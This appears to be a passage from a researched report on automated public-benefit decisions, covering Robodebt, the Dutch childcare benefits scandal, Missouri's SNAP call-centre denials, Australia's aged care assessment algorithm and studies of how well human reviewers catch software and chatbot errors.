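Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. On 27 November 2019, before any trial, the government agreed to a declaration that the debt was invalid because the information it had could not show that she owed the money. Carney had said much the same 32 months earlier.

The declaration formally concerned only Amato, but it was public, it came from a court, and lawyers had started a class action for everyone else eight days before. In May 2020 the government promised to refund all repayments of debts based wholly or partly on averaging. Refunds started on 27 July. By the time the parties settled the class action that November, the government had returned A$707.9 million of the A$751 million. It also cancelled the unpaid debts.

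The 2021 settlement added A$112 million, mostly to compensate people for the time they had gone without their money. Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", but he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class used them to seek an appeal against the settlement, and the government negotiated a new one.

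Beach approved this in June 2026 and set aside the orders that had approved the first settlement. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. The new claim was misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful and harmful, or was recklessly indifferent to both. Beach thought this claim was stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems were well known. But he was approving a settlement and did not find any individual official liable.

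Most people who repaid an averaged debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without further proof, or ask for an individual assessment. People who never paid can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them loss. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

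### When the highest court agreed with the agency

Dutch parents got public rulings from a high court, but for years those rulings made things worse. The Dutch childcare benefit covers part of the cost of daycare. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on parents' estimates, and settles the account later.

Suppose a mother's daycare costs €10,000 a year and the state pays €9,000 of that. She should pay the other €1,000, but can prove she paid only €500. Under a proportionate rule, the state would pay 90% of the €9,500 she can account for, and she would give back €450. The authority instead treated parents in her position as having no right to the benefit and demanded the full €9,000 back.

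Separately, from 2013 the authority used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for risk, and sent those with the highest scores to staff for checking. The staff did not learn why the model had picked a family. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

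The model affected which families the authority scrutinised, but it did not set the €9,000 demand. If the authority had chosen families at random, those it caught would have faced the same demand, though the burden would have fallen more evenly. Officials also did further damage without using the model. In one well-known case, a fraud team stopped payments to some 300 families who used the same childcare agency, without first establishing that each family had done anything wrong. The authority also refused ordinary repayment plans to parents it labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence.

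| Source of harm | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Averaged income and issued demands in bulk | Picked families for checks, partly by nationality |
| Law | Required actual fortnightly income, so the method broke it | The authority and the courts read it as requiring full repayment |
| Officials | Proceeded despite legal advice and did not apply tribunal rulings | Stopped payments to whole groups and refused repayment plans |

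Parents could appeal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases. It accepted the all-or-nothing rule until 23 October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could consider what parents had paid. Before then, a lower court that followed precedent would have upheld the demand for €9,000, and a lawyer could have correctly advised the mother that she would probably lose.

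In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice and criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021. It promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, but working out who qualified and what they had lost took years. The president of the court's administrative division apologised in 2021 for keeping to the strict line for too long.

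The Australian rulings did not stop the errors because nobody had to apply them to other people's cases. In the Netherlands, the authority applied the court's interpretation of the law to everyone, but that interpretation was too harsh. Binding precedent helps claimants only if judges are willing to ask whether the result is reasonable, and it may take many cases before they do.

### Who appeals at all?

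Very few people got a tribunal ruling on averaging. The AAT made about 545 first-tier decisions that dealt with the method, while about 433,000 people received unlawful debts, or roughly one decision for every 800 people. The appeal rate was higher than this, because some people asked only for an internal review and some tribunal cases did not discuss averaging.

Some people believed the letter, and others paid because they could not find their payslips. Many of those who wrote to the court about the 2021 settlement described shame at being branded welfare cheats, which is a reason not to take the debt to a tribunal. People who appeal are therefore a poor sample of those affected, and an agency cannot infer from their success rate how many of the others would have won. Lawsuits like those that Stewart collected are an even more selective sample.

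The two Robodebt settlements show how much it matters whether people have to come forward. The first provided compensation for about 394,000 people, and the government used its own records to identify them and calculate their payments. The second required people to register, and about 125,000 did, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The two groups are not identical, and some people may have decided the money was not worth the effort. But one class member had warned the court that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they needed to register this time.

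### Missouri: denied for not getting through

Some applicants are denied before anyone considers whether they qualify. Applicants for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, must complete an interview. Missouri had federal permission to tell applicants to phone a call centre instead of giving each one an appointment. If an applicant had not been interviewed within 30 days, the state's software automatically denied the application, even if the applicant had been phoning for weeks.

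The May 2024 order in *Holmes et al v. Knodell*, from the US District Court for the Western District of Missouri, describes how hard it was for applicants to reach the call centre. In July 2023 callers waited more than 50 minutes on average, and the phone system cut off 64,053 calls because the interview queue was full. The call centre was open until 6 p.m., but in the first half of that year it routinely began turning callers away by 2 p.m. An automated system also called most applicants, but only once, even if they pressed 2 to say they had no time for an interview then. Applicants could book an appointment by phone only after getting into the queue.

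Missouri denied almost 60,000 applications in 2023 because there had been no interview. In July these made up more than half of all denials.

The software applied the 30-day limit correctly to each of these people, so an ordinary appeal was poorly suited to the problem. An official reading the file would see that the applicant had not completed an interview. The applicant could perhaps prove from her phone records that she had tried, but winning might only entitle her to another interview, and she would have to call the same number to get it.

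Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, describe *Holmes* as a ruling on procedural due process, and the first they know of to find that a call centre violated due process. But the order presents the claims under the Americans with Disabilities Act and federal food assistance law, which requires "timely, accurate, and fair service". The plaintiffs' lawyers also describe the ruling as based on those two laws in NCLEJ's *Federal Court Rules Missouri Violated SNAP Law and the ADA*. The difference matters outside Missouri because a ruling on food assistance law does not automatically help someone who cannot reach an unemployment office.

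### Why the queue feeds itself

Daw and colleagues used call records from the court case to build a mathematical model of the queues. Federal guidance mentions Erlang-A, a standard formula for staffing call centres. The formula assumes that callers who hang up will not ring back, but people who need food usually do.

A simplified example shows what follows from this. Suppose a centre can answer 1,000 calls a day, 1,200 new people ring each day, and 80% of those who fail to get through try again the next day. On the first day 200 people fail, and 160 of them call back. The second day therefore brings 1,360 calls, of which 360 fail. The number keeps rising until it settles at the point where

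total calls = 1,200 + 0.8 × (total calls − 1,000),

which gives 2,000 calls a day. Half of them fail. Of those 1,000 callers, 800 will ring again and 200 give up for good. The number who give up equals the daily shortage of staff time, however persistent people are. Their persistence mainly makes the queue longer for everybody.

The model also includes people who have to call back with more documents and people who must renew their benefits, which Missouri requires every six months. The table shows how many staff four of the state's call centres would need to bring the average wait below one minute.

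| Centre | Staff | Average wait of callers who got through | Staff needed (Erlang-A) | Staff needed (Daw and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | About 33 | 4 minutes | 13 | 52 |
| 2 | 52 | 118 minutes | 125 | 194 |
| 3 | 72 | 88 minutes | 203 | 217 |
| 4 | 51 | 2 minutes | 58 | 58 |

The gap is proportionally largest at Centre 1, but the standard formula fits that centre so badly that its recommended staffing level is lower than what the centre already had. Centre 2 is better evidence. It received about 2,900 calls a day, and by the model's best estimate only about 620 came from new applicants.

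That estimate depends on assumptions, because the state's data do not record who was calling back. The researchers inferred repeat calls from the plaintiffs' accounts, the programme's rules and patterns in daily call volumes, and tried a range of values. Repeat calls almost certainly make the queues worse, but the exact staffing numbers are much less certain.

Missouri had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff. According to the model, it could reach the same target with no extra staff if it cut call length by 75%, or with 50 extra staff if it cut call length by half. At Centre 2, a 75% cut would reduce a 22-minute call to less than six minutes. Staff could hardly conduct a proper eligibility interview in that time, and rushing might replace missed interviews with wrong decisions. Asking people to renew less often would reduce the number of calls without rushing interviews, but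 it may require a change in federal policy.

Unlike the Australian tribunal's rulings, the court's ruling covered the whole system, but the long waits continued. A year later the judge found that the state had made "no progress" and that long waits and wrongful denials had in some respects got worse, according to KCUR (2025), a Kansas City radio station. The court has since ordered the state to take remedial action, according to NCLEJ's *Federal Court Orders Missouri to Take Remedial Action to Improve SNAP Program*. An agency can stop using a bad formula immediately, but shortening waits takes longer because it has to recruit and train call-centre staff.

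### Making one ruling count for everyone

Australia replaced the AAT with the Administrative Review Tribunal in 2024, and wrote several lessons from Robodebt into the new tribunal's law:

- The tribunal must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for government policy or administration.
- Its president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that appear in its cases.
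- A panel that includes the president or a deputy president can hear an important case, and most other members must then consider its decision when similar facts or issues come up.
- The tribunal can order an agency to attend a hearing.
- The Administrative Review Council, an oversight body that lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, just as Robodebt began, is back. It has since published a *Social Security Issues Paper*.

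Kyrou believes that with these powers the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017 at the latest. He may be right, but he was speaking about his own institution, and much depends on whether the president chooses to use them. Other members have to consider a panel's decision but do not have to follow it. Kyrou also acknowledged that an agency could avoid such a decision by offering to settle the case. It might offer Mia her A$2,600 back, and she would have little reason to refuse, but everyone else's debt would remain.

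The agency therefore needs duties of its own. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows otherwise. It also recommended that the agency show senior officials the tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* argues that every agency whose decisions go to the tribunal should learn from its rulings in this way, not only those behind Robodebt.

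An appeal corrects only one case unless the agency has to apply the ruling to the others. To do that, the agency must search its records for every case with the same fault and correct those cases without waiting for complaints. This is easier with a fixed rule like averaging, because the fault is the same in every file. It can also be quick. After accepting that averaging was unlawful, the government used its own records in 2020 to refund 94% of the money in about four months, including to people who had never appealed.

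## What happens when officials cannot change the algorithm's answer?

Australia's tribunal could reject Robodebt's income averaging because the law required the use of actual fortnightly income. Since 1 November 2025, Australia has used the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) to set how much government-funded care older people get at home and how urgently they get it, and the law requires officials to accept the tool's answer. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the IAT to Robodebt. Appealing an IAT decision is in one respect harder than appealing a Robodebt decision, because an official who follows the algorithm is also following the law.

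The IAT is fixed-rule software. The national audit office (ANAO) calls it a "rules-based algorithm" on its page *Aged care single assessment system*. The minister responsible, Sam Rae, expected about half a million assessments this year, according to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026).

### From the living room to a funding level

Joan Bell, an invented widow of 83, lives alone in Ballarat and has started to fall. The Federal Register of Legislation (2024) lists the legal steps between her request for help and a decision: a needs assessment, an approval and a classification. Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law explain how these work in practice:

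1. An assessor visits or phones Joan and records her health, mobility and circumstances in the IAT. The assessor can add any of 11 clinically validated tests, for example of memory or movement.
2. The software works out her classification in three layers. It considers what Joan can do for herself, then how well her existing help meets her needs, and then "compounding factors" that make her case more complicated than those of similar people. The result is a level of Support at Home (there are eight), a place in a more basic home support programme, or no ongoing help.
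3. A separate algorithm gives her a priority category, which affects how long she waits for Support at Home.
4. An assessment delegate, who has the legal power to decide, approves her services under section 65 of the Aged Care Act 2024 and her level under section 78.

Legally, a human delegate makes the final decision. But section 78 requires the delegate to follow the methods in the Aged Care Rules 2025, and section 81-10 of those rules sets the criteria for each level. The department interprets these provisions as ruling out any ongoing level other than the one the software produced. If the software puts Joan at level 3 and the delegate thinks she needs level 5, the delegate has to sign for level 3.

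People usually assume that whoever signs a decision agreed with it or could have refused it. Joan's delegate can check the record and has 42 days to request a correction if it contains an error, but can do nothing if they simply disagree with the result. Arkansas divided the work in much the same way in 2016, when its nurses kept asking the questions but could no longer set the hours of care.

### How the override disappeared

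Liao writes in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department promised assessors an override in its early guidance. The released papers show that officials narrowed it in the last weeks before launch.

On 14 October 2025, two officials agreed on some "dot points on override", including that decisions about levels must follow the rules. Five days later, another official warned that draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". The department blacked out its legal advice and most of the surrounding discussion, so the papers don't show whether the department had meant to end overrides or found out late that its own rules had ended them.

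On 31 October, the day before launch, the department issued a new edition of its assessment manual. Assessors could now override the software only to recommend residential care or certain short-term help, such as end-of-life care. They could not move somebody from level 3 to level 4. The talking points for that day's calls to assessment organisations described this as a clarification, but one entry in a list of likely questions began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments, and that assessors still used their judgement when filling in the form.

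According to the Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, other released emails show that the department warned Rae three days before launch that assessors could not override the algorithm's result. Liao reports that the department did not consult care providers or consumer advocates before removing the override function.

The override button stayed in the software because assessors still needed it for short-term and residential care. Anyone who used it had to give a reason, and the department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with the assessor's employer. The department could have learned more by not restricting it to those types of care, since the reasons given by thousands of assessors would have shown which kinds of people the algorithm was getting wrong.

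### What the trials tested

The department says it tested the tool thoroughly. It ran a three-month trial in 2023 and later used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to improve the algorithm. Yet Liao cites evidence from a Senate hearing that nobody trialled the algorithm before the rollout. Both accounts can be true, because the 2023 trial was mainly meant to collect data to build a classification system.

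Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, reviewed whether the data from that trial, which covered 22,002 assessments, were good enough to build a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. Its remit did not include whether the system would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker. The firm thought it prudent to run such a system for a time before it affected anyone's funding, and urged the department not to rely on the review alone. It also understood that more testing would come first and would help settle how far a person kept the final say.

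Few participants took the memory tests in the first half of the trial, and fewer than 3%, or about 660 people, took each of the tests for incontinence and depression. Taylor Fry thought that few people had probably needed the incontinence and depression tests. This is reasonable, but the trial still provided less evidence about people with these problems.

A commentary in Aged Care Insite, a trade publication, argues that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. That can happen, but errors can also cancel out. Its stronger point is that no studies show how well these assessments predict which services people later use or how they fare.

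### 989 requests for review

Within 28 days of getting the notice, Joan or her registered supporter can ask the department in writing to reconsider her level. Liao counts 989 requests for review from the launch to early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25, or about 141 a month, up from 14. Some of the increase may be due to publicity or to people's unhappiness with the new programme as a whole. Requests were still rare, at roughly one for every 300 assessments, based on half a million assessments a year.

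By early June the department had finalised 606 of the requests:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of finalised requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Unexplained | 65 | 11% |

The last row is the total minus the four published outcomes. The department decided 224 requests on their merits and changed the result in 132 of them, or 59%. If it also decided the 65 unexplained requests on their merits, the share could be from 46% to 68%.

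This does not measure the tool's error rate because, as with Robodebt, people who ask for a review are a poor sample of everyone affected. Some of the 132 changes may also have come from an assessor's mistake or new medical evidence rather than a fault in the algorithm.

The review figures could also undercount errors. When the department affirms a decision, it may have found only that the assessor's answers were right and that the software applied the rules to them correctly. If the rules themselves give people like Joan too little care, some of the 92 affirmed decisions are wrong even though they followed the rules. The 215 withdrawals are also hard to interpret, because some people may have got a new assessment while others gave up.

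### What a reviewer can change

Suppose the assessor visited on a good day and recorded that Joan can shower by herself, although her daughter has twice found her on the bathroom floor. A reviewer can correct a mistake like this and apply the rules again, and Joan may move up a level.

But suppose the answers are all correct and Joan has motor neurone disease, which destroys control of the muscles and can progress quickly. An accurate record of what she can do today doesn't show how much she will lose in the next three months. Liao reports that the tool repeatedly failed to account for the urgency of such cases. An official who reviewed Joan's file would find no answer to correct.

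The same problem arises with funding levels. A reviewer or tribunal takes the delegate's place and has to apply the same rules. If the answers are right but the level is still too low, Joan needs the government to change the rules or a court to find them invalid.

On 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. Unlike a successful appeal, this can help everyone with the diagnosis. But it came after months of publicity, and people with rarer illnesses may have no charity or senator to campaign for them.

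Fixed results can also tempt assessors to falsify answers. An assessor who is sure that Joan needs level 5 might record her answers as slightly worse than they were until the software assigns that level. Joan would get her care, but her file would contain false information, which the department would later use to judge how well the algorithm was working. With an override, the assessor could record her real answers and openly disagree with the result.

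### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into the tool in April 2026. In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission called for human oversight, transparency and review.

The Ombudsman reported on 26 October and found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The fullest account is EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026); the finding on risk assessment comes from The Weekly Times. The main findings were:

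- Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they considered clinically inappropriate.
- The department launched the tool without a meaningful risk assessment.
- Public information did not adequately explain how the answers led to the results.
- The department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One called for a route to review, plain-language explanations and published algorithms, and the other for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

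The Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a departmental official had written that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The software does use equations that a specialist can read. But the published rules covered only the first two layers and left out the equations for the third, so nobody could have worked out Joan's level from the rules alone. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, 11 months after launch. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

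The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. It therefore provides good evidence that the safeguards were poor but little evidence about the tool's accuracy. Other evidence on accuracy is mostly anecdotal. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. These examples can't show how common such errors are, and providers have a financial interest in higher funding levels.

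The government accepted six of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations, but the department only "noted" the most important one, which called for legislation to let delegates substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests.

### The case for a fixed answer

The department mainly argues that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method distributes it consistently. People with similar needs should get the same level of support whichever assessor they see. This concern is serious because the department pays outside organisations to do the assessments, under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, and some may be more generous than others. Families who argue well might also get more from an assessor who has discretion.

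An override would probably also raise total spending, possibly by a lot, because assessors would have little reason to use it to lower someone's level. If the budget stayed the same, other people would wait longer. The petition cites a finding by the television programme Four Corners that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care that assessors had already found they needed. The tool cannot have caused those deaths, which happened before its launch, but longer waits could lead to more of them.

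Rae also says the new system is faster, with a median wait for an assessment of under a month, down from as long as 10 months. This compares a typical wait now with a very long one before. The audit office's average for October 2025, 53.5 days outside hospitals, is a better baseline and still suggests an improvement. However, a faster assessment can produce the wrong level, and letting assessors override the result need not slow the system much if they seldom do so.

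The argument from consistency is weaker than it looks, because the software treats two people alike if they have the same answers, even though their needs may differ in a way that the form does not record. The department could limit favouritism by requiring written reasons for each override and publishing how often each organisation overrides the software. It could then investigate an organisation that raised levels far more often than the others.

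Rae also argues that there has "always been human oversight" because a person carries out every assessment. That person collects the information, but collecting it doesn't give anyone the power to reject the result.

### Escalation or override

In June 2026 the government was conducting a "rapid review" of how the system sets priorities. The review left out human oversight, according to The Weekly SOURCE (2026). Opposition senator Anne Ruston then introduced a bill to restore the override. HelloCare (2026) lists its three parts:

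- Assessors could vary the algorithm's output if their clinical judgement told them it was inaccurate.
- Notices would have to explain how the tool was used.
- People assessed since November 2025 could seek a new assessment.

On 2 July the Senate passed the bill, which the Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored, according to The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reported that day that a government concession on the tool had not satisfied its critics. The bill also needs the approval of the House of Representatives, and the petition accuses the government of blocking it there.

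The government prefers what it calls an escalation pathway for complex cases. In the version Liao describes, assessors could change the information in the system, but the algorithm still determined the funding. The version Parliament passed in October goes further. An assessor can advise that the tool is unsuitable for someone's complex condition, and if a delegate in the department agrees, the person gets "an alternate clinically informed approach". The pathway starts on 11 January 2027 and appears to be the review route for exceptional circumstances that EconoTimes mentions.

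| Route | Who can use it | What can change | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correction | The delegate, within 42 days | An error in the record | Available |
| Reconsideration | The older person or a registered supporter, within 28 days | The answers, and the level that follows from them | Available |
| Escalation pathway | An assessor, if a departmental delegate agrees | The method, for complex conditions the tool cannot properly assess | Starts 11 January 2027 |
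| Ombudsman's proposal | The delegate | The result, if clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests | Not adopted |
| Override bill | A qualified assessor | The result, if clinical judgement says it is inaccurate | Passed by the Senate only |

Rae has called escalation and override "importantly different", and for some people they would be. If Joan has motor neurone disease, her assessor can probably make a good case for escalation. But if she has ordinary arthritis and the software has given her too little help, her condition may not count as complex. The assessor could correct her level under the bill but might not be able to under the pathway. How many people the pathway helps will also depend on how often the department's delegates say yes. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the government's plan "a sensible approach", but wanted independent advocates to take part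 and asked how people could appeal.

In a November interim report, a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. According to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026), the committee found that flawed scoring was causing severe delays and forcing vulnerable people into hospitals or residential care too early. These claims about harm are stronger than the Ombudsman's, but they don't include the missing error rate.

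Yesil also points out that an override would not fix the software. If one assessor raises Joan's level, the next person with her condition still depends on another assessor noticing the same fault. The government has announced an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, and expects to publish its report in the first half of 2027. Until the pathway opens in January, a delegate who thinks Joan's level is wrong but can find no error in her answers has to sign it.

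## How often do human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

An override would help Joan only if her delegate noticed that level 3 was too low for her. Agencies often respond to worries about automation by promising that a person checks every case, as Nevada does for its unemployment appeals. That promise doesn't indicate how many mistakes the person catches. In experiments, reviewers have corrected anywhere from less than a fifth to more than half of a machine's mistakes, and they have also changed correct answers to wrong ones.

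### What an override rate hides

The catch rate is the share of a machine's wrong results that a reviewer corrects. The acceptance rate is the share of its correct results that the reviewer leaves alone, and the spoil rate is the share of correct results that the reviewer makes wrong. An agency can calculate these three rates only if it knows the right answers. The override rate, the share of all results that the reviewer changes, is much easier to calculate.

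Suppose two agencies each use software to decide 1,000 claims, and the staff at both change 26 of the results.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong results from the software | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong results that staff correct | 16 | 20 |
| Correct results that staff spoil | 10 | 6 |
| Total overrides | 26 | 26 |
| Mistakes left at the end | 14 | 186 |

Agency A and Agency B both have an override rate of 2.6%, but Agency A has good software and attentive reviewers, while Agency B's reviewers miss nine mistakes in ten. Anyone who saw only the override rates could conclude that the software at both agencies is nearly always right. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because the software may be bad or the staff may distrust good software.

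Review reduces mistakes only if staff correct more results than they wrongly change, and this gets harder as the software improves. If a reviewer at Agency A caught all 20 mistakes but wrongly changed 3% of the 980 correct results, the review would leave 29 mistakes instead of 20. This count gives every mistake equal weight, but an agency might reasonably accept several undeserved payments to avoid one wrongful refusal.

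### Planting known errors

A supervisor can tell the two agencies apart by adding claims with deliberately wrong results to the ordinary ones and counting how many of these seeded errors the reviewers correct. With 50 seeded errors each, Agency A's staff should catch about 40 and Agency B's about five. Fifty errors are enough to show a difference that large, but not to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 70%.

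The test also gives an estimate of how many mistakes the software makes. If Agency B's staff catch 10% of the seeded errors, and someone confirms that 20 of their overrides corrected real mistakes, the software probably made about 200 mistakes.

Testing reviewers with seeded errors works only if those errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Swapped digits in a wage are easy to plant but also fairly easy to spot. A better seed for a case like Denise's would be a recommendation to deny that overlooks a text message on page 14 of the file. The supervisor must also withdraw the seeded claims before anybody receives a notice. The test should include some cases with results known to be correct, to see how many the staff wrongly change.

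*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software testing, recommends tracking over time what share of deliberately planted errors reviewers catch, and comparing how often they override the machine with its measured error rate. It argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing its work, even if the official process describes it as review.

### Research before chatbots

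Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Most earlier research on automation bias in government concerned scores and predictions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable.

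Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. In one experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype. The 1,345 civil servants in another experiment, run soon after the childcare benefits scandal, did not show this pattern.

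American judges often see a score for the risk that a defendant will miss court or reoffend. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the evidence on how judges use these scores. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without a score. A separate study of 62 judges found that some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it and others did worse. The better judges were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The worse ones tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct.

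Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in this research that judges rely too much on scores. That is somewhat reassuring, but a judge usually hears from both sides before deciding and has long experience of similar defendants. A benefits official may have neither advantage when a chatbot gives a fluent answer about an unfamiliar rule.

### Caseworkers who saw wrong answers

The best evidence from benefits work comes from a Los Angeles study, *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), in which 125 caseworkers answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance rules. They worked for nonprofits that help people apply, and averaged four years' experience. A control group of 31 answered without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers set in advance how many suggestions would be wrong, from none to 21.

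The table shows the share of correct answers on the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

The last column shows the catch rate. When the suggestion was wrong, caseworkers still answered correctly 19% of the time, and they would have been right twice as often with no suggestion. Many missed easy questions that they would probably have got right alone, as accuracy on these fell from 75% with no suggestion to 30% with a wrong one. But only four questions were easy, so the fall might be quite different with another set.

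Caseworkers also replaced about 27% of the correct suggestions with wrong answers. Those who saw the best chatbots, which were 96% to 100% accurate, scored only 76%, so they would have done much better by copying every answer. Caseworkers' estimates of a chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04), and they agreed with poor chatbots about as often as with excellent ones.

Even so, the suggestions helped overall. The control group scored 49% on the full test, and the chatbot group scored 70%. Even the caseworkers with the worst chatbots scored 57%.

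Gosciak and colleagues asked caseworkers not to look anything up, the suggestions cited no sources, and caseworkers typically spent less than 40 seconds on a question. The questions were also deliberately hard. An agency adjudicator usually knows one programme better than these caseworkers did and can open the case file. The 19% catch rate is therefore a reasonable guide to how often reviewers catch mistakes when they have to rely on memory, but it is probably too low for reviewers who can check the evidence.

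Perceived fairness, as well as accuracy, is a reason to keep a person in the process. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that people see machine adjudication as less fair than human judging. But a reviewer who catches one mistake in five protects claimants much less than most of them would expect.

### Law students who could check the source

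Reviewers do better when they can compare each answer with the document it is based on. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested this on debt cases in Los Angeles. In a default judgment, the court rules for the party that sued because the other side never responded, so a court employee may be the only person who checks the claim. For each legal requirement, the software recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and highlights the passages in the filings that support its answer.

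Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly chose which students could use the software.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last payment date proved and claim in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount of the debt proved | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address proved | 85% | 89% | 92% |
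| Chain of ownership of the debt proved | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students with the AI were more accurate than either students alone or the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, and about a quarter faster than students alone. But their lead over the AI alone was only one to three percentage points and was not statistically significant. On the remaining requirement, they were less accurate than the AI alone.

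Each group made 1,428 decisions. The published percentages imply about 165 mistakes for students alone, 104 for the AI and 90 for the two together. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the AI's mistakes, so no more than about 50 of the 104 can have remained. To reach a total of 90, the students must have overturned around 40 correct recommendations, or 3% of them. This estimate is rough because the percentages are rounded, but it explains why students improved the final result so little despite catching most of the AI's mistakes.

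Some students also accepted a wrong recommendation on points that unaided students got right, so citations reduced automation bias but did not remove it. Only eleven of the reviews involved a fault that should have blocked judgment completely. Unaided students found it in eight of them, and students with the AI found it in nine.

These results should apply fairly well to the parts of a benefits claim that involve checking dates, amounts and documents against a list of requirements. They are less relevant to Denise's hearing, because the referee has to decide whether to believe her or her former employer, and no highlighted passage can settle that.

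What the software shows the reviewer also matters. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with 206 law students. Highlighting parts of a legal complaint cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, according to Worledge and colleagues. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

### Trials without a catch rate

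In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with eight Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims like Denise's. The officials wrote follow-up questions for claimants and employers in old cases. In alternate weeks, they had an AI tool that suggested topics and drafted questions, which they could edit. Quality reviewers then compared the questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

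The tool made no significant difference to quality and saved an average of four seconds, yet all eight adjudicators called it useful. The two who said it often helped them find new topics wrote clearly better questions with it and caught up with their colleagues, but two people are too few to base a policy on.

In 54% of comparisons, the reviewers preferred the AI's unedited questions to those the agency had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. But questions that adjudicators wrote without AI did slightly better against the originals, 56% to 26%, perhaps because these adjudicators had no backlog or because they knew that someone would judge their work. People probably also check more carefully when they know that researchers are watching, which is a problem for any experiment on human review. Enthusiasm for a tool can also fade. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*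 reports that caseworkers in Los Angeles tended to use an AI chatbot less as a 14-week pilot went on.

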